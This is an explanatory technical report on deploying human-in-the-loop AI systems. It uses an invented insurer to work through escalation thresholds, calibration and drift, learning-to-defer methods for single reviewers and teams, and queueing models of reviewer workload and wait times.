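# Human-in-the-loop AI: practical challenges of deployment on real-world problems

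## What a human-in-the-loop system is and how deployment changes it

In a human-in-the-loop AI system, a person must or may act on individual outputs before they become final. For example, a fraud analyst releases or blocks a payment that a model has marked as suspicious, a radiologist corrects a machine-written report on a scan, or a programmer decides whether a coding agent (software that carries out a task in many steps on its own) may delete a file. Organisations build these systems because models make mistakes that nobody can list in advance, and because lawmakers have begun to require them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

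*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning people's responses train the model further. The paper's own definition covers the quite different jobs of giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data.

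### Labelling, deciding and monitoring

Data annotators label examples with the right answers, and a model learns from those examples. They influence later decisions indirectly, and much of their work is finished before the system is deployed. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) contrasts an annotator with a manager who can override an algorithmic hiring recommendation. Computer scientists call both humans in the loop, although only the manager can change what happens to a particular applicant.

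The reviewer is the person who checks, corrects or decides individual cases that the machine has processed. Baum and Laux distinguish between a "gate" and a "switch" for this review. At a gate, nothing happens until the person acts, as with a mandatory sign-off, so work stops when the reviewer is off sick. With a switch, the output takes effect by default and the person can only stop or change it, so work continues in the reviewer's absence. They reserve "in the loop" for the gate and call the switch "on the loop", but the broader definition above covers both, provided that the person can still reach the individual output in time.

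Other writers define the term differently. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "AI-in-the-loop" when a person makes the decisions and the AI only advises, and "human-in-the-loop" when the AI drives the process and calls on people selectively. The second kind of system has a gate only for the cases it sends to a person.

Monitoring concerns the running system as a whole. The person monitoring it looks at error rates, complaints and changes in the incoming cases, and can retrain the model, change its settings or switch it off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this systemic oversight, distinguishes it from real-time oversight of single outputs, and notes that it often uses data gathered over days or weeks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published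 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides monitoring into six categories that range from whether the system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on society.

One person may both make decisions and monitor the system. For example, a radiologist can correct a report and also tell the developers that the same mistake keeps recurring. Baum and Laux see a tension in this, since someone whose action keeps the process running may become too involved to judge it objectively. From here on, this report covers deciding and monitoring, and discusses labelling only where reviewers' decisions become training data.

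### An insurer with six reviewers

The running example is an invented insurer that processes 10,000 claims a day. For each claim, a model recommends payment or refusal and estimates the risk that its recommendation is wrong. The insurer employs six reviewers at $40 an hour to check its recommendations. Each check takes six minutes, so it costs $4, and each reviewer does 80 a day.

The six reviewers can check 480 claims a day, or 4.8% of the total, for $1,920. The other 9,520 go through on the model's recommendation alone. Each reviewer's 80 six-minute checks fill exactly eight hours, with no time for a break, a phone call or a difficult claim. To check every claim, the insurer would need 125 reviewers and $40,000 a day.

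An error that nobody catches costs $200 on average, including the money lost and the rework. Rework is the later human work that the error causes, such as letters, corrections and a second payment run. One missed error costs as much as fifty checks, which is why the insurer employs reviewers and why it matters so much which 480 claims they see.

### One claim, from arrival to retraining

In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe how cases move through an anti-fraud department, drawing on their experience at the travel site Booking.com. The insurer's process is broadly similar. Suppose a customer claims $1,400 for a damaged car door.

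The model recommends payment and estimates a 3% risk of error. If that estimate is badly wrong, every later step is based on a mistaken assessment of how doubtful the claim is.

An escalation rule then determines whether the claim goes to a reviewer. The simplest rule escalates any claim whose estimated risk is above a set level, called the escalation threshold. Many organisations add rules written by investigators, for instance to stop a new kind of fraud before the model has learned to recognise it. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses two thresholds on a fraud score. The system approves cases below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to an analyst. Under any such rule, an error that the model makes with high confidence can pass without a person seeing it.

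If the rule escalates the car door claim, the claim waits in a queue until reviewers have dealt with the earlier ones. If 600 claims reach the queue in a day and reviewers have time for only 480, either customers wait longer or reviewers spend less time on each claim.

A reviewer opening a claim sees the invoice, the photographs and the model's recommendation, which she can accept or override. Gaube and colleagues list what an overseer needs for this choice to be meaningful, including usable information, enough time, the authority to act and a feasible way to intervene. Even with all of these, she may accept a wrong recommendation because it came from a machine, a tendency known as automation bias.

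The insurer then takes the final action by paying the claim, refusing it or asking for more documents. Even a sound correction achieves little if the insurer has already paid.

The insurer records the recommendation, the reviewer's decision and whatever it learns afterwards. This record can mislead because the reviewer's decision is not always correct, and a refusal often removes the chance to find out whether it was. Tax and colleagues make the same point about blocked transactions, which leave a suspicion of fraud but no proof.

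Finally, developers use the record to update the model. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes the basic loop, in which the system raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Every investigation also produces a label, the recorded true answer for that case, and the model learns from it. As *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out, analysts see the cases the model is least confident about rather than a random selection, so an update can carry their mistakes and the gaps in what they saw into the next version.

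### Error types, calibration and drift

A model that looks for bad cases can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a warning about a case that is in fact good; for the insurer, a recommendation to refuse a valid claim. A false negative is a bad case that the model lets pass, here a recommendation to pay an invalid claim. The harm falls on different people. In the fraud setting of Tax and colleagues, a false positive obstructs a genuine customer or wastes an investigator's time, while a false negative allows the fraud to succeed. Deng accordingly sets separate limits for two quantities:

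- Pr(fraud | approved), the share of automatically approved cases that are fraudulent
- Pr(legitimate | blocked), the share of automatically blocked cases that are legitimate

The insurer's flat $200 for either kind of error is a simplification. Real errors differ in cost, and some costs, such as damage to a firm's reputation, are hard to express in money.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. A model that states its risk of error is well calibrated if Pr(error | stated risk = r) = r for every value of r. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 insurance claims a 2% risk of error, and nobody reviews its recommendations. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 recommendations will be wrong and the insurer will lose about $4,000. If 60 are wrong, the insurer will lose $12,000, three times what the stated risk implied.

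This is separate from ranking. If all the stated risks were halved, the claims would stay in the same order, but every figure would be too low. An insurer that reviews the 480 riskiest claims would still review the same ones, but an insurer that weighs each claim's risk against the $4 cost of a check would review too few. Developers can correct the probabilities afterwards with methods such as Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from the raw scores to the observed frequencies, but they need labelled cases that the model did not train on. Tax and colleagues caution that a correction that fits those cases may not fit the latest live data, particularly where fraudsters adapt and the fraud rate changes quickly.

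Drift is a change over time in the cases or conditions that alters how often the model errs. Statisticians distinguish three forms, writing X for what the model can observe about a case and y for the true answer:

- A change in P(X), the mix of cases. After a hailstorm the insurer receives far more claims for dented roofs.
- A change in P(y), the overall share of bad cases. Invalid claims rise from one in a hundred to three in a hundred.
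- A change in P(y | X), the meaning of the same evidence. A garage that used to be honest begins to bill for repairs it never made, on invoices that look just as they always did.

Drift can be sudden or gradual, and it can also recur, as when fraudsters retry an old trick. Tax and colleagues note that updating a model earlier in the process can also cause drift, because it changes which cases reach the later one.

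### What laboratory studies hold fixed

Developers mostly test AI systems before release in controlled settings, and Rao and colleagues observe that such tests cannot account for the dynamics of real use. Experiments on people who work with AI have a similar limit, because a researcher testing whether an explanation changes people's decisions has to hold other conditions constant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, seven simulated the AI, and twenty let participants give their own answer before they saw the advice. The insurer's reviewers, by contrast, are professionals, and the recommendation is already on the screen when they open the claim.

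Studies usually give participants plenty of time. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) asked participants to assign 63 tasks to a human or an AI worker, with a minimum of five seconds per task and no maximum. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) delayed the button to the next page so that participants would read the news article. At the insurer, each extra minute spent on one claim leaves less time for the next. Some studies do impose time pressure. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) took an assignment that job applicants had been given several days to complete and compressed it into 30 minutes. This reproduces the pressure of a deadline, but hardly that of checking dozens of claims in a day.

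Experimenters also choose the mix of cases. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), the share of images that showed the target was 75%, 50% or 25% in one experiment, and 90%, 50% or 10% in another. Operations often deal in much rarer events, and rarity changes what a warning is worth. Take an invented detector that flags 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and run it on two sets of 1,000:

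| | Test set, half of it bad | Live stream, 2% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 500 | 20 |
| Bad cases flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Good cases flagged by mistake | 25 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 27% |
| Share of unflagged cases that are bad | 9.5% | 0.2% |

The detector is the same in both columns. A reviewer who learned from the test set that a flag is nearly always correct would find that almost three in four flags in the live stream are false alarms.

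In an experiment, the researcher knows the true answers beforehand, so they are available immediately. Evaluators of live systems often assume the same, which *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls null latency. In practice, a bank confirms a fraud after the dispute closes, and a loan default happens months after the decision. An insurer may learn that it wrongly refused a claim only if the customer complains. Late or missing answers also make drift harder to detect. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that, without true labels, monitoring can detect only a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X). It would miss a garage that started cheating if its invoices looked the same as before.

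The model stays the same in a laboratory study, but in deployment the supplier decides whether it changes. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* gave every participant the same version of one commercial model. *Pairit* (2026), which presents a platform for live experiments with people and AI, lists changes in version, price and access among the risks for any study built on a commercial model. A company that rents its model faces the same risks, and what its reviewers have learned about the old version's weaknesses may not hold for the new one.

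Participants in an experiment seldom have other work to do, but the insurer's reviewers also answer customers and train new colleagues. They may work under productivity targets too, and Gaube and colleagues warn that such targets reward quick acceptance of the machine's output. Checking the system also takes reviewers' time. Deng counts each audit of an otherwise automated case against the same capacity as ordinary review. An audit uses that capacity immediately but provides evidence only once the true answer is known. Auditing a random 1% of the claims the insurer does not escalate, about 95 a day, would use a fifth of its 480 daily checks.

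Some methods for assigning cases have not accounted for this limit. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) criticised existing methods for this and proposed one that respects each person's capacity. Under the older methods, if one expert consistently outperformed the model and all the other experts, the best assignment was to send that expert every case. At the insurer, one person would then receive 10,000 claims a day, or 1,000 hours of work.

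## Choosing which cases go to a person

A check pays for itself when the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost. Let r be the probability that the model's recommendation is wrong, L the loss if the error stands, and c the cost of a check. Reviewers do not catch everything, so the prevented loss also depends on the catch rate k, the share of the machine's errors shown to a reviewer that the reviewer corrects or blocks. The rule is to escalate a case when

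r × L × k > c, which is the same as r > c / (L × k)

For the insurer, c is $4 and L is $200. If its reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, the escalation threshold is 4 / (200 × 0.8) = 2.5%. The car door claim has a 3% risk, so it just qualifies for review. Checking it costs $4 and prevents an expected loss of $4.80.

This calculation assumes that reviewers never spoil a good recommendation. If they override 1% of the correct ones, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 3.7%, and the car door claim no longer qualifies for review. Such a small rate matters because most recommendations are right. Among 100 claims with a 3% risk of error, a reviewer would have about three wrong recommendations to correct and could spoil any of the other 97.

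### When reviewers run out of time

The rule may select more claims than the reviewers can check. Suppose that the model's estimates are accurate and that an ordinary day's claims divide like this:

| Risk of error | Claims | Expected errors | Cost of checking them all | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 480 | 96 | $1,920 | $15,360 |
| 2.5% to 10% | 520 | 26 | $2,080 | $4,160 |
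| Below 2.5% | 9,000 | 90 | $36,000 | $14,400 |

A 2.5% threshold selects 1,000 claims, enough work for 12 or 13 reviewers. The insurer has only six, so it has to raise the threshold to 10%, which 4.8% of claims meet. More than half of the day's errors, 116 of 212, are then in claims that nobody checks, even though the model's estimates are perfect.

The last claim reviewed has a 10% risk of error. Reviewing it is worth 0.10 × $200 × 0.8 = $16 and costs $4, so one more review slot would be worth $12 net. Economists call this the shadow price of capacity. A seventh reviewer could check 80 more claims a day, which would be worth at most 80 × $12 = $960 after review costs. The actual value would be somewhat lower because each further claim is a little less risky than the one before.

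Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*. Each person or model has a shadow price, and a case should go to whichever has the highest expected accuracy minus that price. With one person and one model, the person should get as many cases as she has time for, starting with those where her advantage over the model is largest. In one test, a human annotator and a neural network split the classification of noisy images, and assigning images by estimated advantage produced fewer errors than assigning them at random. However, the assignment method received the right answer immediately after each decision, which the insurer's method would not.

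Review can help more on cases that look clear than on cases that look doubtful. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe social media platforms that estimate how harmful a post is and send the borderline ones to reviewers. Suppose harmful posts score above zero, and there are two invented types of post. Posts of the first type all score between −0.2 and 0. In the second type, nine posts in ten score −3 and one in ten scores +17, so the average is −1. The first type is closer to the border, so reviewers get those posts and find nothing to remove. The second type stays online without review, including the one post in ten that is seriously harmful. Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts for each reviewer, so reviewers' time is very scarce.

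The catch rate varies between cases too. If the insurer's reviewers catch only 20% of errors in claims for water damage, checking such a claim at a 15% risk prevents an expected loss of $6. Checking a car claim at a 5% risk and the usual 80% catch rate prevents an expected loss of $8. An insurer that ranked claims by risk alone would check the water damage claim first, even though checking the car claim prevents a larger expected loss.

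### Comparing the person with the model

The oldest formal escalation rule, now known as the reject option, leaves out the reviewer's skill. C. K. Chow studied it in 1970. It lets a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty. Mozannar and Sontag explain in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that if the penalty is c for declining and 1 for an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. At the insurer, a check costs 4/200 = 0.02 times as much as an error, so the classifier would need to be at least 98% confident. Allowing for an 80% catch rate lowers this to 97.5%, which is equivalent to the earlier 2.5% threshold.

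Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that people are not equally good at every case. In their hypothetical example, a model that detects melanoma performs badly on tumours without pigment, so the reject option sends those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. They proposed training the escalation rule on the person's errors as well as the model's, and called this learning to defer. They proved that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the person's expected loss is the same on every example.

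Mozannar and Sontag's training procedure starts with a set of past cases. For each one, the developers need what the model can observe (x), the true answer (y) and the person's decision (m). From these they train a classifier h(x), which gives an answer, and a deferral rule d(x), which equals 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the classifier keeps it. They want to minimise the errors of the whole system:

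Pr(h(x) ≠ y and d(x) = 0) + Pr(m ≠ y and d(x) = 1)

Either the classifier or the person decides each case, and only the decider's mistakes count. The best rule is therefore to defer to the person whenever she is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer.

A computer cannot easily minimise this quantity directly. Most small adjustments to the model change no decision at all, so they give no hint about which way to adjust next. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother objective by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The insurer's model would then give every claim three scores, for pay, refuse and defer, and convert them into positive shares that add up to one. The loss on each training case is

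−log p(true answer) − [m = y] × log p(defer)

where [m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 if she was wrong. When the reviewer was wrong about a claim, training raises only the share of the true answer. When she was right, training raises the share of "defer" as well, and the two compete.

Over many similar claims, each option's share settles in proportion to how often that option is right. Suppose that paying is correct for 90% of a group of claims, refusing is correct for the other 10%, and the reviewer gets 95% of them right. These figures add up to 195%, and dividing each by that total gives 46% for pay, 5% for refuse and 49% for defer. The system defers because that share is the largest.

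This version treats the reviewer's time as free. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a common way to include its cost, in which each deferral costs a fixed β, plus α if the person is wrong. If α is $200 and β is $4, the insurer should defer only when the reviewer improves the chance of a right answer by more than two percentage points. The five-point improvement in the example is therefore enough to justify deferring.

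Mozannar and Sontag tested their method mostly with simulated experts. In one test they simulated an average annotator from the labels that fifty people gave each image. The annotator alone was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system reached 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for an older method that estimates the classifier's and the person's confidence separately and picks the higher. But the combined system deferred 48% of the images, while the older method deferred 21%. The insurer can review 4.8% of its claims, so it could not defer enough of them to get the extra accuracy.

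In a further test, on hate speech on Twitter, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets more often if they were in African-American English, by 23 percentage points. The simulated expert's gap was only three points, but when the older method divided the tweets between the classifier and the expert, the overall gap grew to 45 points. Adding fairer reviewers therefore does not guarantee a fairer result, and an organisation that wants to know whether its system treats people equally has to measure the combined decisions.

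### Deferring to a team

Few organisations have the records that this training requires. Early methods for several experts were designed for data in which every expert had decided every training case. At the insurer, only one of the six reviewers handles each claim, so the other five decisions are missing. Its records also cover only the claims that the old rule escalated. Reviewers also improve with practice, and they take holidays or leave, so a rule trained on last year's team may send claims to people who are away or have left.

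Alves and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai designed a method for these conditions in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. It has three parts:

- A classifier estimates how likely each case is to be fraud.
- A second model takes a case and the identity of an analyst, and estimates how likely that analyst is to decide it correctly. Because one model covers the whole team, it can learn from a single decision per case.
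- A solver takes a batch of cases, such as a day's work, and finds the assignment with the best expected result that gives each analyst no more than her quota.

Alves and colleagues apply the quotas only in the last step, so a manager can change them every morning without retraining anything. They also train the classifier separately from the deferral rule. Mozannar and Sontag train the two together, which can leave the classifier poorly trained on the cases likely to be deferred. Alves and colleagues point out that such a classifier will do badly on a day when few analysts are available and it has to decide those cases.

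They tested the method on a public data set of one million artificial bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these roughly equally among nine simulated analysts and the classifier. The second model learned from about 2,900 past decisions by each analyst. The six test scenarios differed in how many applications the alert model flagged and in how heavily they penalized false alarms relative to missed frauds.

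On average, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. It did significantly better than the strongest earlier method in five of the six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning alerts at random. In one of the middling scenarios, counting a missed fraud as one unit, errors cost 4.6 units per 100 alerts with the classifier alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.6 with the earlier method and 3.4 with the new one. Involving the analysts, even with random assignment, therefore accounted for about half of the improvement over the classifier alone.

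These results probably overstate how well the method works, because a fixed formula generated the analysts' mistakes. Real analysts get tired, learn from each other and may react to the assignments themselves. Alves and colleagues warn that if the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, her error rate will rise and she may get a worse appraisal than her peers. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new data as the analysts change.

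Much of this may not be worth the effort for the insurer. Its simple rule needs one catch rate, and the next improvement would be a separate rate for each broad type of claim. Modeling each reviewer requires thousands of decisions with known true answers, which an insurer often learns late or never.

### Errors the model is sure about

All of these rules depend on risk estimates, and errors do the most harm when the estimates are too low. In the earlier calibration example, 1,000 claims had a stated risk of 2% and a real risk of 6%. A 2.5% threshold would send none of them to a reviewer. Checking them all would cost $4,000 and prevent $9,600 of losses, so the insurer would miss a net saving of $5,600 even if it had reviewers to spare. If every stated risk is a third of the real one, a 2.5% threshold on stated risk is equivalent to a 7.5% threshold on real risk.

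A well-calibrated model can still make such errors, because calibration concerns averages. Suppose 1,000 claims each have a stated risk of 1%, and ten of the recommendations are wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated on these claims, but eight of the ten errors are among 20 claims from a garage that has recently turned dishonest. Checking one of those 20 claims would prevent an expected loss of $64, but no threshold on the stated risk can separate them from the other 980.

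Drift can produce both problems. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model drift as a switch to worse conditions in which the same risk score implies a higher expected cost. In their model, the best threshold falls during drift, although it rises with the backlog. If every real risk at the insurer doubled while the stated risks stayed the same, the threshold on stated risk should fall from 2.5% to 1.25%. The six reviewers could not check the extra claims, so they would still see the same 480, and the net value of one more slot would rise from $12 to $28. If only the dishonest garage changed, the ranking would be wrong, and more reviewers would help only if there were enough to reach the bottom of the list.

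Even getting a usable estimate from a language model is difficult. A developer can ask the model to state its confidence, or generate several answers to the same question and count how many agree. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) examined agreement among 20 answers from small Qwen models. The share of answers that agreed was a fairly good guide to accuracy on school mathematics problems, but almost useless on medical exam questions. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models, with four billion parameters, was right 79% of the time, and the smaller one 68%.

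Whether 79% is good enough depends on how much a review costs relative to an error. In the simulations of Saketos and colleagues, a review cost a quarter as much as an error, so letting such an answer stand could make sense. At the insurer, a review costs a fiftieth as much as an error, and a 21% risk is more than eight times the threshold. Much larger models may give a better signal. A confidence figure written out by the model is a different signal from agreement, and needs to be checked separately against true answers from the same kind of case before anyone sets a threshold on it.

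Such comparisons are hard to make in operation, because the insurer learns the right answer mainly for the claims it escalates. Suppose reviewers check five claims with a certain confidence score and find that the model was right on all five. A simple system would estimate the model's accuracy at that score as 100%, stop escalating those claims, and receive no further evidence that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues found this failure in a version of their algorithm that relied on the observed average.

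Their remedy is to act on a pessimistic estimate, roughly the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far does not rule out. After n right answers in a row, this estimate is

exp(−(ln T + ln ln T) / n)

where T is the total number of cases the system expects to handle. With T at 10,000, five right answers out of five give an estimate of only 10%, so the system keeps escalating. It takes 452 right answers in a row before the estimate exceeds the 97.5% accuracy that the insurer's basic threshold requires. That is nearly a full day's work for the six reviewers, for a single confidence score, and the method assumes that the reviewers themselves are never wrong.

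### Escalating cases whatever the stated risk

Random checks can reach any claim, however confident the model is, but they find few errors. Suppose the insurer uses 24 of its 480 daily checks on randomly chosen claims that it would not otherwise escalate. In the earlier example, 116 of 9,520 such claims (1.2%) contained an error. The 24 random checks would prevent about $47 of losses a day, while the checks they replace would have prevented at least $384. The random checks would select a claim from the dishonest garage about once every 20 days. They are worth their cost mainly because they measure how often the model's confident recommendations are wrong.

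Lykouris and Weng propose a more targeted version, an algorithm that sends some posts to reviewers mainly because the answer would improve later decisions on similar posts. To protect reviewers' time, it allows at most one such post in the queue.

Mandatory categories are better at stopping errors if someone can predict where the errors will be. The insurer might send a reviewer every claim from a garage it has never dealt with, or every claim of a type new to the model. If such a category contains 100 claims a day, 100 other claims with a risk of at least 10% go unreviewed. The category is therefore worthwhile only if its real risk is also above 10%, whatever the model's estimate. Fixed categories are also easy to avoid once people know about them. For example, if the insurer checks every claim above $10,000, a fraudster can ask for $9,900.

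The original formula can handle escalation by irreversibility, because an error that the insurer can undo costs less than one it cannot. With a review slot worth $16, the threshold is 16 / (L × 0.8), where L is the cost of the error. The threshold is 10% for an error that costs $200, 1% for an irreversible error that costs $2,000, and 0.1% for one that costs $20,000, so almost every case of that last kind goes to a reviewer. If the insurer can correct an error for $20, the threshold reaches 100% and no review is worthwhile.

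The same reasoning applies to a coding agent. A programmer can let it edit files freely if an earlier version is always available, and require approval before it deletes data that has no backup. The model's confidence then matters much less, because at a threshold of 0.1% even a large error in the estimate rarely changes the decision. However, the programmer has to judge correctly which actions are irreversible, and approval has to come before the action takes effect.

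## Queues, delay and the number of reviewers

The escalation rules so far include the cost of a reviewer's time but not how long a case waits for review. At a 10% threshold, the insurer's six reviewers receive an average of 480 claims a day, exactly as many as they can check. Their utilisation, the share of their available time that arriving work takes up, is then 100%. The number of claims varies from day to day, however. If the reviewers run out of claims on a quiet day, they can't save the unused time for a busy day, when the surplus claims stay in the queue. On average they have no spare time to clear that surplus, so the backlog tends to grow in the long run.

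### Why waits rise sharply near full utilisation

Suppose the six reviewers pass injury claims to one specialist, who needs ten minutes on average for each. Five claims an hour take up 50 minutes and leave her ten to spare. If she falls an hour behind, she needs about six hours to catch up, because new claims keep arriving. At 5.7 claims an hour she has only three spare minutes, and catching up takes about 20 hours, by which time she has probably fallen behind again.

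The mathematicians Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchin worked out the average wait in such a queue in the early 1930s. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply their formula to people who review the output of AI systems:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

- W is the average time a case waits before anyone starts work on it.
- m is the average human time that a case needs, including any rework.
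- C is the attention the team supplies, in hours of work per hour. For one specialist it is 1.
- ρ is the utilisation, λm/C, where λ is the average number of cases that arrive per hour.
- c² is the squared coefficient of variation, the variance of the human time per case divided by the square of its average. It is zero if every case takes equally long.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, and that utilisation is below 100%. If the specialist's ten minutes have a c² of 0.25, which means a standard deviation of five minutes, she keeps claims waiting for these times:

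| Claims per hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 4.8 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 31 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 56 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 5.94 | 99% | 10 hours |

Between 90% and 99% utilisation, the number of claims rises by a tenth and the wait becomes eleven times as long.

At the same utilisation, claims wait less for a team with a shared queue than for one person, because each claim can go to whoever is free first. Bartolucci and Vivo treat a team as a single, faster worker, so C is 6 for the insurer's six reviewers. If the insurer raises the threshold slightly, so that the reviewers receive 456 claims a day, they work at 95% utilisation. A claim then waits about 12 minutes, if their six-minute checks vary as much as the specialist's work. The 24 checks left unused each day would have saved the insurer about $290, after subtracting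 the cost of doing them.

That margin is easily lost. If breaks and phone calls take half an hour out of each reviewer's day, the team can do only 450 checks a day, so 456 claims is too many. Claims also arrive in clusters, such as after a hailstorm. An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman accounts for this by replacing the 1 in (1 + c²) with a measure of how irregular arrivals are. The measure equals 1 for random arrivals. If it is 4, the team's 12-minute wait becomes 40 minutes.

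### When faster drafts make the queue longer

Now suppose that an AI system drafts a decision on each injury claim, and the specialist reviews the draft in four minutes. In 3% of claims she misses an error, and the claim costs her 100 minutes of rework. The average human time per claim is 4 + 0.03 × 100 = 7 minutes, three minutes less than before. Even so, claims wait longer:

| Five claims an hour | By hand | With AI drafts |
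|---|---|---|
| Average human time per claim | 10 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Utilisation | 83% | 58% |
| c² | 0.25 | 5.94 |
| ρ/(1 − ρ) | 5 | 1.4 |
| (1 + c²)/2 | 0.625 | 3.47 |
| Average wait | 31 minutes | 34 minutes |

While the specialist spends 100 minutes repairing one claim, about eight others arrive and wait behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo call this combination, less human time per case but a longer wait, the variance wedge. Writing H for work by hand and A for work with AI drafts, and τ for the average human time per case, they show that AI shortens the queue only if

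(1 + c²_A)/(1 + c²_H) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − ρ_A)/(1 − ρ_H)

The left side measures how much less predictable the work has become. The right side is how much unpredictability the queue can absorb, which grows with the time saved and with how busy people were before. For the specialist, the left side is 5.55 and the right side is 5.10, so the condition narrowly fails.

It holds once she receives more than about 5.1 claims an hour. At 5.5 claims an hour, AI drafts cut the average wait from 69 minutes to 43, but at three they raise it from 6 minutes to 13. In Bartolucci and Vivo's own example, a task takes an hour by hand or half an hour to review, and 15% of reviewed drafts come back as rework. AI drafts then shorten waits only if manual work would fill more than 76% of the team's time. An organisation that tests such a system in a quiet department may therefore see waits lengthen, even though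 it would shorten them in a busy one.

Long repairs add more to the average wait than frequent ones. If the specialist missed half as many errors, the average wait would fall from 34 minutes to 14. If she missed as many as before but repaired each in 50 minutes, it would fall to 8. Both changes reduce the average human time to 5.5 minutes, so a manager couldn't tell from that figure alone which one shortens the wait more.

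The wedge in this example is small, and its size depends on what is counted. W excludes the time spent working on the claim itself. If that time is included, a claim spends 41 minutes with the specialist on either route, and the 97% of drafts that need no rework are finished a little sooner than by hand. Bartolucci and Vivo also add the rework to the original visit, as if the specialist discovered her mistake at once. If the faulty claims come back later, at random times, the formula gives a wait of just under 32 minutes, almost the same as by hand. She could also take new drafts before rework whenever she finishes a job, in which case standard results for priority queues give a wait of about 20 minutes for a first review and about 47 minutes for rework.

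For an overloaded team, the average human time matters more than its variation. Seven injury claims an hour would need 70 minutes of manual work, so the backlog would grow without limit. AI can stop this only if review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the job by hand. Here that is 7 minutes against 10, but if 6% of drafts came back instead of 3%, nothing would be left of the saving. The share of cases that has to take the AI route is

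x = (λτ_H − C) / (λ(τ_H − τ_A))

which comes to 48% for the specialist. Just above that share the queue is stable but very long. Even if every claim takes the AI route, the average wait is 108 minutes.

All of this assumes that somebody counts the rework. If the complaints department repairs the faulty claims, the specialist spends four minutes on each claim, the average wait in her queue falls to one minute, and the project looks like a great success. Meanwhile, the complaints department has 15 minutes of extra work for every hour she works.

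### Why a long queue leads to less checking

The calculations above hold the review time fixed at four or six minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo also let the reviewer choose it. She looks at a draft and forms an estimate π of the probability that it contains an error. Each further minute of checking removes the same share of the remaining risk, so after r minutes the probability that an error survives is π × e^(−κr), where κ measures her skill at checking. An error that survives costs K. A minute of her time costs θ, which includes the delay she causes to everyone still waiting. She minimises

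θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The best policy is to pass a draft unchecked if π is below θ/(κK), and otherwise to spend ln(κKπ/θ)/κ minutes on it.

For the insurer's reviewers, K is $200. If six minutes of checking catch 80% of errors, κ is about 0.27 per minute. In a quiet period a minute costs only the reviewer's wage, $0.67. Suppose that a long queue raises the cost to four times as much:

| | A minute costs $0.67 | A minute costs $2.67 |
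|---|---|---|
| Claims passed unchecked | below 1.2% risk | below 5% risk |
| Time spent on a claim with a 3% risk | 3.3 minutes | none |
| Time spent on a claim with a 10% risk | 7.8 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Errors caught at a 10% risk | 88% | 50% |

The car door claim from the earlier example, with its 3% risk, gets no check in the busy period. The reviewer skips it because that is the best choice overall when other people are waiting, not because she is tired or careless. An insurer that set its escalation threshold using the catch rate from a quiet month would therefore overestimate how much reviewers would catch in a busy one.

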